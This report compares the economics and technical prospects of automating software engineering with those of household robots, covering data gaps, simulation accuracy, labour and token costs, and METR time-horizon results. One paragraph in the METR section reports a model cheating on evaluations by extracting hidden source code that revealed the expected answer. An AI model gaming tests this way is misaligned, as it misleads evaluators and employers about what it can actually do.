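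Erdil argues that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so the same tasks would be hard for both if natural selection had not favoured some skills over others. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil also defends forecasting from first principles, because extrapolating from existing systems has a poor record. Frey and Osborne, for example, predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Later developments proved that prediction wrong, and generative AI then helped to disprove a newer extrapolation.

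Other replies came from readers of AI as Normal Technology. One wrote that the paradox was never meant to cover every task, and only expresses the irony that chess is trivial for a simple computer while filling a dishwasher is not. Another offered an explanation that doesn't involve evolution, arguing that a chess position fits into 32 bytes, while no practical amount of storage could fully describe a flower. A robot can put a flower in a vase without a full description of it, but it has to work out which details matter, whereas a chess program is given them. A third objected that "hard" can mean difficult to learn, laborious or unpleasant. Housework is often laborious and sometimes unpleasant but seldom difficult to learn, so whether the paradox applies to it depends on which meaning is intended.

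Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in small worlds with fixed rules and failed outside them, perhaps because abstract reasoning depends on evolutionarily older abilities and cannot be learned separately. Coding agents are evidence against this dependence, at least for software, because they learned mainly from text and can write and correct programs without ever having moved an object.

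The sampling objection is a good reason not to use the paradox as a general law. It matters less for a comparison between two particular kinds of work, where the difference in machine performance is clear. But if no general law explains that difference, it need not last. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which used to be a standard illustration of the paradox. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. Sight is an ancient and valuable skill, so by Erdil's criteria it should have been among the last skills that machines acquired.

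### Code is public and movement is not

Programmers have published enormous amounts of code as part of their ordinary work, while cooks and cleaners leave no comparable record. A robot needs examples that link what it sees to how it should move, but even a video of someone chopping an onion does not record the angle of each joint or the force of the grip.

Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The figure is plausible, since someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 86,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount of training text for a large language model in 2024. The largest robot dataset reported at the time covered about one year.

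Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, sees no quick way to close the gap. Remote operators can record a robot's movements while they steer it, but eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data, Goldberg told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for narrow jobs, and letting them collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Most of the data concerns a single task, but the company has also used it to teach its robots to stack packages.

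One reply, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, accepts that the data gap is large but estimates that 1,000 robots, helped by simulation and human video, could close it in 0.7 years for perhaps a billion dollars. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. A single robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous operation, or 70,000 after allowing for idle time and repetitive data. The post divides that figure by 1,000 for the number of robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video.

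The last two divisions are generous. The post assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. These add up to 21 years of data, rather than the 100 implied by dividing by ten twice, so the project would take 3.3 years. The post also raises the possibility that neither source can teach a robot about contact between its gripper and an object, in which case the 1,000 robots would need 70 years.

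In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", the paper reported 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces, with 10,000 more arriving each week. The company's next model, described in *GEN-1*, used half a million hours. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics announced a model trained on more than a million hours of video from cameras worn by people.

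| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 (human video) | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for large language and vision models | about 880 million | 100,000 |

Collecting 10,000 hours of data a week, Generalist AI would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. Its claim can be right only if it collects data far faster or robots need far less data than language models. Robots may need less, since nobody knows how many hours of movement are worth an hour of reading, and Generalist AI found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the amount.

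Models that learn from human video weaken the data explanation most directly, because people can record their chores without a robot. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that the error in predicting hand movements fell by a nearly constant amount each time the hours doubled. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed while increasing only the human video, from none to 7,831 hours, and success on four real tasks rose with every increase. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites another study, HumanScale, which found that human data could outperform an equal number of hours of robot data.

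These results do not quite refute Goldberg, who was writing about ordinary internet video. The new datasets mostly come from body-worn cameras, with hand positions tracked or labelled. Each further gain also requires much more video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the average score of Dyna's model on 14 tasks, after some additional training on robot data, rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 53% with a million. That is 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 95% would take more than six billion hours, unless more robot data or better methods reduced the amount needed. Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself.

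A robot that learns a new chore from a few examples, instead of the usual hundreds, would also weaken the explanation. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports 59% average success on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. The model had already trained for more than eight months on general physical data, so the need for data had moved from the individual task to a shared model.

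It is less clear how far this extends to unfamiliar homes. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who designed a set of household challenges, told Scientific American that changing the table, the lighting or the sock might make an impressive robot fail. He also said that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times more data. But he had been too pessimistic about some tasks that seemed to need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, after more demonstrations.

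Roboticists remain divided on whether data will be enough to solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a May 2025 debate in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that it would. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus holds that models built from physical principles cannot capture tasks such as folding laundry at all. Aude Billard replied that physical tasks vary endlessly and real data is scarce, so systems built on data alone may be brittle. Leslie Kaelbling added that they may work until they suddenly don't, which would be dangerous in a robot carrying hot pans.

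### Programs are easy to test and rerun

Besides learning from human data, a model can learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires cheap attempts and a reliable way to score them. Programming meets both requirements because a computer can run a program against a set of tests, record which ones pass, restore the original files and start again with nobody present.

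Coding models can practise on a much larger scale than robots. If 10,000 copies of a coding model each make one attempt a minute, they make 14.4 million attempts a day. A robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt, and then waits a minute for someone to crumple it again, makes 480 attempts a day. Matching the coding model would take 30,000 robots, along with people to reset the shirts. Robots that practise with glasses will also break some of them.

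Narayanan mentions the lack of automatic checks as a possible limit on reasoning too. A program can check at once whether it has won a chess game, but no machine can write millions of legal arguments and immediately check which are good. If such checks are what matters, then within software engineering, writing a function that has to pass known tests should be automated early, and working out what a customer needs should be automated much later. An explanation based on evolution or on public code would not predict such a sharp division.

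Better automatic scoring would reduce this disadvantage for physical tasks. RynnValue, a system described in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, learns to estimate how much time remains before a task is finished. Its training labels come from the timestamps of recordings, so nobody has to rate the recordings by hand. Using it to score practice raised a robot's success rate on real tasks from 52.5% to 72.5%. A system like this can replace the person who judges the folded shirt, but someone still has to crumple the shirt for the next attempt, and the folding is no quicker.

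### Simulations get contact wrong

A good enough simulation would solve both problems, because a simulated robot can practise faster than real time, record every movement and break nothing. Goldberg notes that this already works for flying, walking and backflips. It works poorly for handling objects, where the outcome depends on slight deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

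In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured such errors. They recorded about 1,560 physical trials with a motion-capture system accurate to the millimetre, then recreated 14 kinds of experiment in three widely used physics simulators. They entered the measured properties of each material, such as its friction and stiffness, and left the other settings at their defaults. No simulator was accurate throughout. The errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of soft objects, which occur in household tasks such as putting down a plate, shaking out a sheet and squeezing a sponge.

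Engineers could probably improve on a simulator's default settings by tuning it to one task. Perfect accuracy may also be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully matched simulations reliably predicted which robot control systems would do better in reality. Generalist AI showed its GEN-1.5 model a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, and a real robot then carried out the task, even though the model's general training had included no simulated data. The demonstration only had to show what to do, because the model had learned the physics from other data.

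Another possibility is to learn the simulator itself from video. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a model on 44,000 hours of first-person recordings to predict what will happen when a robot acts, including with unfamiliar objects. Such a model could replace some physical trials if its predictions are accurate. However, Wang and colleagues found that the video models they tested often produced motion that was broadly right but had the wrong acceleration or transferred the wrong amount of momentum between objects. A robot trained in such a simulator could learn to grip too hard or let go too late.

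Robots mastered walking before handling objects, which is the opposite of what the argument from evolution predicts if a skill's age determines how hard it is to reproduce. Animals have been moving around for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than primates have had dexterous hands. The quality of the simulations, which have worked well for walking, fits the actual order better. A defender of the evolutionary account could reply that skilled hands were especially valuable to human ancestors, but Erdil's criteria offer no way to weigh a skill's value against its age.

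## What an hour of work costs from a person, a coding agent and a household robot

In the United States, an hour of software engineering costs two to four times as much as an hour of housework, depending on who is paying, so a coding agent can cost more per hour of work than a household robot and still be cheaper than a person.

### What people cost

The median American software developer earned $65.38 an hour in May 2025, 3.8 times the $17.07 earned by the median maid or housekeeping cleaner, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Other household skills pay about the same as cleaning, with restaurant cooks earning $17.98 and dishwashers $16.73. The survey leaves out the self-employed and anyone a household employs directly, so it describes people who clean hotels and hospitals better than people who clean private homes.

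Employers also pay for leave, insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. In March 2026 these benefits made up 30.8% of what private employers spent on professional staff and 23.2% of what they spent on service staff, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Applying those shares to the two median wages gives about $94 for an hour of a developer's time and $22 for an hour of a cleaner's, a ratio of roughly 4.3. By this estimate, the developer costs slightly more than a private-sector employee at the 90th percentile of wages, whose total cost is $89.70 an hour. Both estimates are rough because the benefit shares are averages for broad groups, and the professional group, for example, includes nurses as well as engineers.

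Households pay well above the cleaner's wage. *House cleaning prices in 2026*, a guide from Housecall Pro, which sells software to home-service businesses, gives a typical rate of $30 to $80 an hour per cleaner. It also gives a typical price of $140 to $220 for a standard clean, based on 1.56 million service entries from the company's customers. In one example, a business pays a cleaner $20 an hour for a two-hour job and spends another $8 on supplies, $6 on travel and $12 on overheads. To make a 25% margin, it needs to charge the household $88, or $44 an hour.

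People who hire a cleaner without going through a company usually pay less. Cleaning tasks booked on the odd-jobs platform Taskrabbit averaged $33 an hour in February, according to Taskrabbit's *How Much Does House Cleaning Cost?* (2026). Independent cleaners on Care.com, a marketplace for domestic help, ask for $21.29 on average, according to its guide *How much does house cleaning cost in every state?*

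A robot kept in the house has no travel or booking costs, so it competes with the price a cleaning company charges rather than the wage it pays its cleaners. At $44 an hour, that price is almost half the cost of a developer's time, while the wage comparison puts housework at a quarter. Because expensive labour is worth automating sooner, software's advantage on this count is about half as large as wages suggest, at least for households that use a cleaning company.

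Going by Bureau of Labor Statistics averages, a household of two adults that does its own chores spends about 17 hours a week on them: ten on food, a little under five on cleaning the interior and a little over two on laundry. Women do about two-thirds of this work, averaging 1.6 hours a day compared with 0.8 for men. A robot that could clean and do laundry but not work in the kitchen would save such a household at most seven hours a week.

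Housework also comes in blocks, so a household robot would be busy on some days and have little to do on many others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' detailed time-use table, only 16% of people do laundry on an average day, but those who do spend about an hour on it. About 23% clean the interior, for 1.4 hours, and 65% prepare food or clean up after it, for 1.1 hours.

These ratios would be different in a poorer country. Suppose a developer there costs an employer $12 an hour and a cleaner costs a household $2. The developer then costs six times as much as the cleaner, a higher ratio than in the United States. But both workers are cheap relative to machines, because model providers charge about the same per token everywhere and a robot's motors are no cheaper there.

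### What a coding agent's tokens cost

Model providers charge separately for input (the text a customer sends to the model), output (the text the model generates) and cached input (text the provider has already processed and stored). Anthropic charges $8 for a million tokens of input to Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, and $40 for a million of output, a fifth less than it charged for the previous version. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. Google Cloud has charged $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon since 1 December 2026, after a promotion that refunded half of what customers paid.

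The cost of an hour's work at these prices depends on how many tokens the work takes. Suppose that an agent takes 100 steps to do a task. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the text, of which the model generates 500, so the text is 200,000 tokens long by the end. If the provider caches all the earlier text, the customer pays for 200,000 tokens of new input, 50,000 of output and, because the agent resends the earlier text at every step, 9.9 million of cached input.

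| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Cost of the 100-step session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $14.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $5.58 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.78 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $2.88 |

These costs are all small next to the $94 an employer pays for an hour of a developer's time. The table cannot show which model is the best value, because models take different numbers of steps and succeed at different rates. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which would offset part of Astra's higher price.

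Caching affects the cost of a session more than the headline prices do. Without a cache, the same session on Fable would cost about $83, close to the developer's hourly cost. The cost also grows faster than the session's length, as Oz notes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. Even with a cache, the customer pays a little for each stored token at every step, so doubling the session to 200 steps multiplies the cost on Fable by 2.7, from $5.58 to $15.16. Agents can limit this growth by summarising old text or by handing parts of the task to other agents that start with a short text of their own.

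Tokens are cheap partly because customers share the chips, so a chip can serve others while one customer's agent waits for a test to finish. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second when serving many customers at once, a million tokens cost 83 cents. The 50,000 output tokens in the example take less than a minute of chip time.

Providers also use prices to shift demand to quiet hours. Google Cloud charges half the standard rate for requests that can wait and 1.8 times the standard rate for requests that take priority. Anthropic offers a mode that runs Fable up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price. A firm can run a coding task overnight at the lower rate, but a household robot has to make dinner when the family needs it.

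### Falling token prices and growing bills

Since 2023, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year according to one estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), and by a factor of 13 a year according to another. Better hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 a year, and more efficient algorithms for running the models for a factor of about three. Together these would cut the cost of a fixed workload by at least a factor of four each year. The rest comes from competition and from improvements in how providers serve their customers, neither of which can keep reducing prices indefinitely. The paper also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms for training models become about six times more efficient each year.

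At the slower rate, a fourfold fall in price each year, the $5.58 session would cost $1.40 a year later and 35 cents the year after that. But these savings apply only to a customer who is content with the same ability. Many customers move to a better model when one comes out, and its price may be higher or lower. Google charges three times as much for input to Gemini 3.5 Flash as for input to Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model in the same line. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol.

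Spending can also rise because tasks get longer. An agent that used to spend ten minutes on a bug may now spend days on a whole system, directing hundreds of other agents. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced models may need much more compute, and that a large share of useful work may require those models. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it. Shortages of chips or memory also raise prices, because providers have to pass their higher hardware costs on to customers.

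None of this makes the original task more expensive. If a firm spends more on tokens because its agents now do work it used to give to people, the rising bill reflects further automation. The extra spending is a problem only when it goes to failed attempts, or to small improvements that nobody would have paid a person to make.

### What a household robot costs

1X has priced its home robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month ($5,988 a year) on a lease. Lease payments reach $20,000 after 40 months, so buying is cheaper only if the robot lasts longer than that, even before repairs. Rivière and Denain suggest that a service contract could make robots more accessible by making the supplier responsible for maintenance and repairs. They also think $20,000 would be low enough to open up a large consumer market if the robot could fold laundry and clean on its own with more than 90% reliability.

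Much cheaper robot bodies are on sale. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports a starting price of 26,900 yuan ($3,968) for the R1, a two-armed humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, and 9,998 yuan (about $1,475) for a consumer robot called Bumi. A San Francisco start-up sells the Nori A3, a household robot that owners can customise and teach new tasks, for $1,688 (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). The company planned to assemble only 100 of them in its second batch. Kuavo humanoids from the Chinese company Leju were far more expensive, selling for an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025.

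A manufacturer cannot keep selling robots for less than their parts cost, so these prices suggest that the motors, sensors and chips in a small humanoid body cost at most a few thousand dollars. A $4,000 body may still lack the strength, hands or safety features needed for housework. It may be able to dance on a stage but not lift a full pan, and a household would also need software to run it.

Robot bodies are getting cheaper quickly by the standards of machinery. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell from about 593,000 yuan ($87,000) in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 ($25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, though some of the fall may reflect a shift towards smaller robots. An analyst quoted in China Daily credits cheaper Chinese components and larger production volumes, which spread development costs over more robots. Unitree makes more than 90% of its core components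 itself. Its prices fell by a factor of about two a year, while the price of a fixed level of language model ability fell by a factor of five to 13 a year.

Some companies aim for a lower price by giving the robot less to do. Sacra's *Household robots must replace paid hours*, a note from a firm that researches private companies, reports that the start-up Sunday is aiming for less than $10,000 with a robot that picks things up and does other simple chores. The note compares a robot at NEO's prices with the $10,000 to $12,000 a year that some households spend on a housekeeper. The lease would cost half to three-fifths as much, so it would pay for itself if the robot replaced that share of the housekeeper's hours. Few households spend close to $10,000 a year on a housekeeper, and Sacra expects those that do to buy robots first.

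### An hour of programming

The formula for the cost per accepted result can now take real prices. Consider a coding task that takes a person one hour and costs an employer $120, somewhat more than the $94 estimated for the median developer. Inference costs 3% of that, or $3.60 per attempt, a ratio in line with tests of coding agents. A developer spends ten minutes checking each attempt, which costs $20, and half the attempts succeed. If there are no fixed costs and a failed attempt does no harm,

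c = ($3.60 + $20)/0.5 = $47.20.

The agent costs 39% as much as the developer. Of the $47.20 total, $7.20 pays for inference and $40 pays for the developer's time, so free inference would only cut the cost to $40. The cost would fall to $15.20 if the developer needed two minutes instead of ten for each check, or to $26.22 if 90% of attempts succeeded. If inference became ten times as expensive, at $36 an attempt, the total would be $112, still slightly below the cost of doing the task by hand.

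Retrying does not help if the same half of the tasks fail every time. If the developer tries the agent once and does the failed tasks by hand, the average cost is $23.60 + 0.5 × $120 = $83.60. A second attempt at the failed tasks would raise it to $95.40. The agent still saves money in both cases, although much less than the formula suggests. A developer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail would do those by hand from the start and pay about $72 on average.

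In the invented low-wage country, where a developer costs $12 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs only $2, but inference still costs $3.60. The formula gives $11.20, or 93% of the cost of doing the task by hand. An agent that clearly saves money in California would barely break even there, and would lose money with a more expensive model or a longer session. If the price of inference fell fourfold, the cost would drop to $5.80, while the American employer would save only about another $5 on a task that costs $120 by hand.

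### An hour of chores

The largest cost of a household robot is fixed, however little the robot does. NEO's lease works out at $115 a week. If the robot replaces ten hours of human work a week, each hour costs about $11.50. If it replaces two, each costs about $58, more than most cleaning companies charge.

The slower the robot works, the longer it has to run to replace those hours. The table assumes the robot takes five times as long as a person, which is within the range Rivière and Denain report. It also gives the cost to a household that buys the robot for $20,000 and uses it for three years. None of the figures include electricity, repairs or remote help.

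| Human hours replaced per week | Robot hours per week | Robot hours per day | Cost per human hour, leased | Cost per human hour, bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.4 | $57.58 | $64.10 |
| 7 (all cleaning and laundry for two adults) | 35 | 5.0 | $16.45 | $18.32 |
| 10 | 50 | 7.1 | $11.52 | $12.82 |
| 17 (the same, plus all food preparation and cleanup) | 85 | 12.1 | $6.77 | $7.54 |
| 28 | 140 | 20.0 | $4.11 | $4.58 |

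A household that pays a company $44 an hour would break even on the lease if the robot replaced 2.6 hours of work a week. A household that hires a cleaner at $21.29 an hour would need it to replace 5.4 hours. A robot that could do all the cleaning and laundry could probably replace that many hours in either case, without its hardware getting cheaper. In the low-wage country, however, a leased robot would cost twice as much as a cleaner even if it worked 20 hours a day.

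The last row reflects Rivière and Denain's point that long working hours can make up for low speed. A $20,000 robot that runs 20 hours a day for three years works for 21,900 hours, at a cost of 91 cents an hour. At a fifth of human speed, it needs five hours to do what a person does in one, so the figure to compare with a cleaner's hourly wage is about $4.60.

An ordinary household does not have 28 hours of these chores a week, and much of the work has to be done at particular times. The robot can fold laundry while everyone is asleep, if it is quiet, but it has to cook just before dinner and wash the dishes just after. If it takes five times as long as a person, a meal that takes a person 40 minutes to prepare would take the robot more than three hours. A household robot will therefore always be idle some of the time, unless it is given other work, such as gardening, or belongs to a company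 that sells cleaning by the hour.

A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how much it is used. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from shipping containers, costs $300,000 to $500,000, according to Rivière and Denain. If one costs $400,000, lasts five years and works 16 hours a day, it costs $13.70 an hour, and it appears to work faster than a person. NEO costs a twentieth as much to buy, but if it does two human hours of work a week, that work costs more than four times as much per hour.

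### Wear, remote help and failure

Every cost that depends on running time grows as the robot slows down. Electricity is the smallest of these costs. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 200-watt robot working at a fifth of human speed uses 18 cents' worth for each human hour it replaces. Compute could cost far more. If the robot needed one of the $3-an-hour chips to itself, compute would cost $15 per human hour replaced, more than the lease at ten hours a week. A smaller onboard chip that costs $2,000 and runs for 50 hours a week over three years would reduce this to about $1.30.

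Wear can raise the hourly cost. The figure of 91 cents assumes that the robot survives 21,900 hours of work. If its joints and hands last only 10,000 hours, running it for 20 hours a day will wear it out in less than 17 months, and the cost rises to $2 per robot hour, or $10 per human hour replaced. A lightly used robot might become obsolete before it wears out. Repairs costing a tenth of the purchase price each year would add $3.85 per human hour replaced if the robot replaces ten hours of human work a week, and over $19 if it replaces two.

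Remote help can undo the savings even when the robot seldom needs it. Suppose an operator costs $22 an hour and the robot needs help for 3.6% of its working time, as may have been true of the packing robot that Physical Intelligence described. The robot takes 50 hours to replace ten hours of human work, so it needs 1.8 hours of the operator's time, which adds about $4 to the cost of each human hour replaced. If the robot needs help 20% of the time, the operator works ten hours a week to save the household ten, and remote help alone costs as much as employing a cleaner. Doubling the robot's speed would halve this cost if it still needed help for the same share of its time.

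When a household robot fails, someone has to redo the chore and may have to replace whatever the robot broke. Suppose a leased robot attempts 20 chores a week that would each take a person half an hour. The user spends two minutes checking each chore and redoes the failures by hand. Half of the failures also cause $20 of damage each. At 90% reliability, the robot fails at two chores a week, so it saves the user 8.3 hours instead of ten and causes $20 of damage. The next table gives the cost per hour saved at three levels of reliability and three prices for the robot.

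| Chores completed successfully | Lease at $499 a month | Half-price lease | Free robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $49.65 | $36.36 | $23.08 |
| 90% | $16.22 | $9.31 | $2.40 |
| 99% | $12.69 | $6.45 | $0.22 |

A free robot that fails half the time costs more per hour saved than a $499-a-month robot that succeeds nine times in ten. At a 50% success rate, halving the lease still leaves the household paying $36 an hour, more than the average cleaner on Taskrabbit charges. Once the robot succeeds 90% of the time, a lower price helps more than better reliability. Raising the success rate to 99% saves only $3.53 an hour at the full price, while halving the lease saves about $7. Cheap robot bodies such as the R1 therefore cannot make an unreliable robot worth having, but they will matter a great deal for households once robots can do the work.

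The coding agent in the earlier example also failed half the time and still cost less than half as much as a person. To match it, a robot with the same success rate would have to be cheap, be in frequent use and avoid causing damage. Lower hardware prices meet only the first of these conditions.

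## Tests of coding agents and the cost of running them

In the coding example, half of the agent's attempts succeed and inference costs 3% of a developer's pay. Both assumptions are in line with results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the same software tasks to agents and to skilled people, so it can compare them directly.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

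Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

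METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near certain success on short tasks to near certain failure on long ones:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^b must be 1/4, and for p to be 99%, it must be 1/99. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of ten hours and a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

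Retries recover only some of an agent's failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, retrying every failed task once would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 58%, and further retries could not raise it above 67%. One retry would raise it to 75% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

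### Time horizons in 2026

The horizon of the best agents has grown from seconds to days in about seven years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

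| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The horizon has grown faster than even people who follow it closely expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

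The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's results using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model available on 1 September 2026. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about nine and six hours for the models whose internal use OpenAI and Google, respectively, have published data on.

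All of these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. When METR (2026) expanded that suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

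*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much such errors matter. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the present pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size matters much more for deciding which task to give an agent today than for predicting when agents will manage longer ones.

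Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes. Advancing from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases, so some of the fast early growth in horizons may overstate how quickly agents were improving.

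When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model tested on its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. Employers also have to detect and assess cheating, but they lack METR's team of reviewers.

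### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most software engineering is messier. An engineer has to interpret vague requests, remember why a colleague wrote some odd code three years ago, and leave the code in a state that others can maintain. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

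The people whom METR times are also new to each task, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Someone who already knows the code would often finish much sooner. A week-long horizon therefore covers less than a week of work for an employee who knows the code.

Agents have made less progress on work that depends on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff nevertheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern fits the explanation that models improved quickly at programming because training could reward results that a computer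 can check.

Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Naam's comparison of METR's results with data from inside AI companies shows the largest gap. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from METR's results for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that popular forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

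Naam also responds to critics who raised the problem of impossible tasks, to which an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tasks that are all possible, and b is 1. If 15% of its real assignments are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls from ten hours to two and a half. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to half an hour. A few impossible assignments could therefore explain much of the gap, even if the agent is no worse at the rest. But the employer still has to pay for the failed attempts and for someone to identify them.

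These results support the technical version of the claim about software, but only for partial and supervised automation. Agents can complete long, well-specified engineering tasks, though people still have to specify the tasks and judge the results.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

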